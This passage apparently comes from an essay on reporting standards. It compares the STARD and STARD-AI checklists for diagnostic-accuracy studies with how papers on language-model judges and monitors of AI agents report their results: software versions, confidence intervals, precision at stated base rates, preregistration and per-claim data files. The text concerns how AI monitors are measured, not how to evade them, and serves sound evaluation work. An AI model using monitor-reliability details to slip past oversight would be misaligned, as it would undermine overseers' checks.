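STARD 2015 covers most of the model report, but it doesn't include predictive values at several base rates. It also includes items that the model report leaves out, such as a participant flow diagram, a registration number and sources of funding. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes software version numbers and whether the condition is distributed in the data as expected among the intended users.

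The version of the serving software matters even when the model stays the same. When Mohammadi reran the judges on newer serving software, 111 of the reply-only judge's 400 verdicts changed, but only 8 of the step-checking judge's did.

Recent papers on language-model judges vary widely in how much they report. Fiedler says it is common to publish raw judge scores with no correction or confidence intervals. Collot and colleagues give all four counts for the judges in their examples, but no intervals. Advani's comparison of a detector with a judge gives precision on two test sets with very different base rates. Mohammadi comes closest to the model report, giving intervals, precision at a stated base rate, software versions and all 2,000 raw verdicts. Mohammadi also published predictions before running the experiment that varied the judge's evidence and instructions, much as medical researchers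 register a study in advance.

A checklist alone may not change much. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported only 1.4 more items on average after the first version of STARD appeared in 2003. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five mentioned following STARD. Unlike medical researchers, testers of monitors often have data with no patient records, so they can publish a file with one row per claim, listing the label, verdict, suspicion score, agent, domain and task. Readers can then calculate most of the missing figures.
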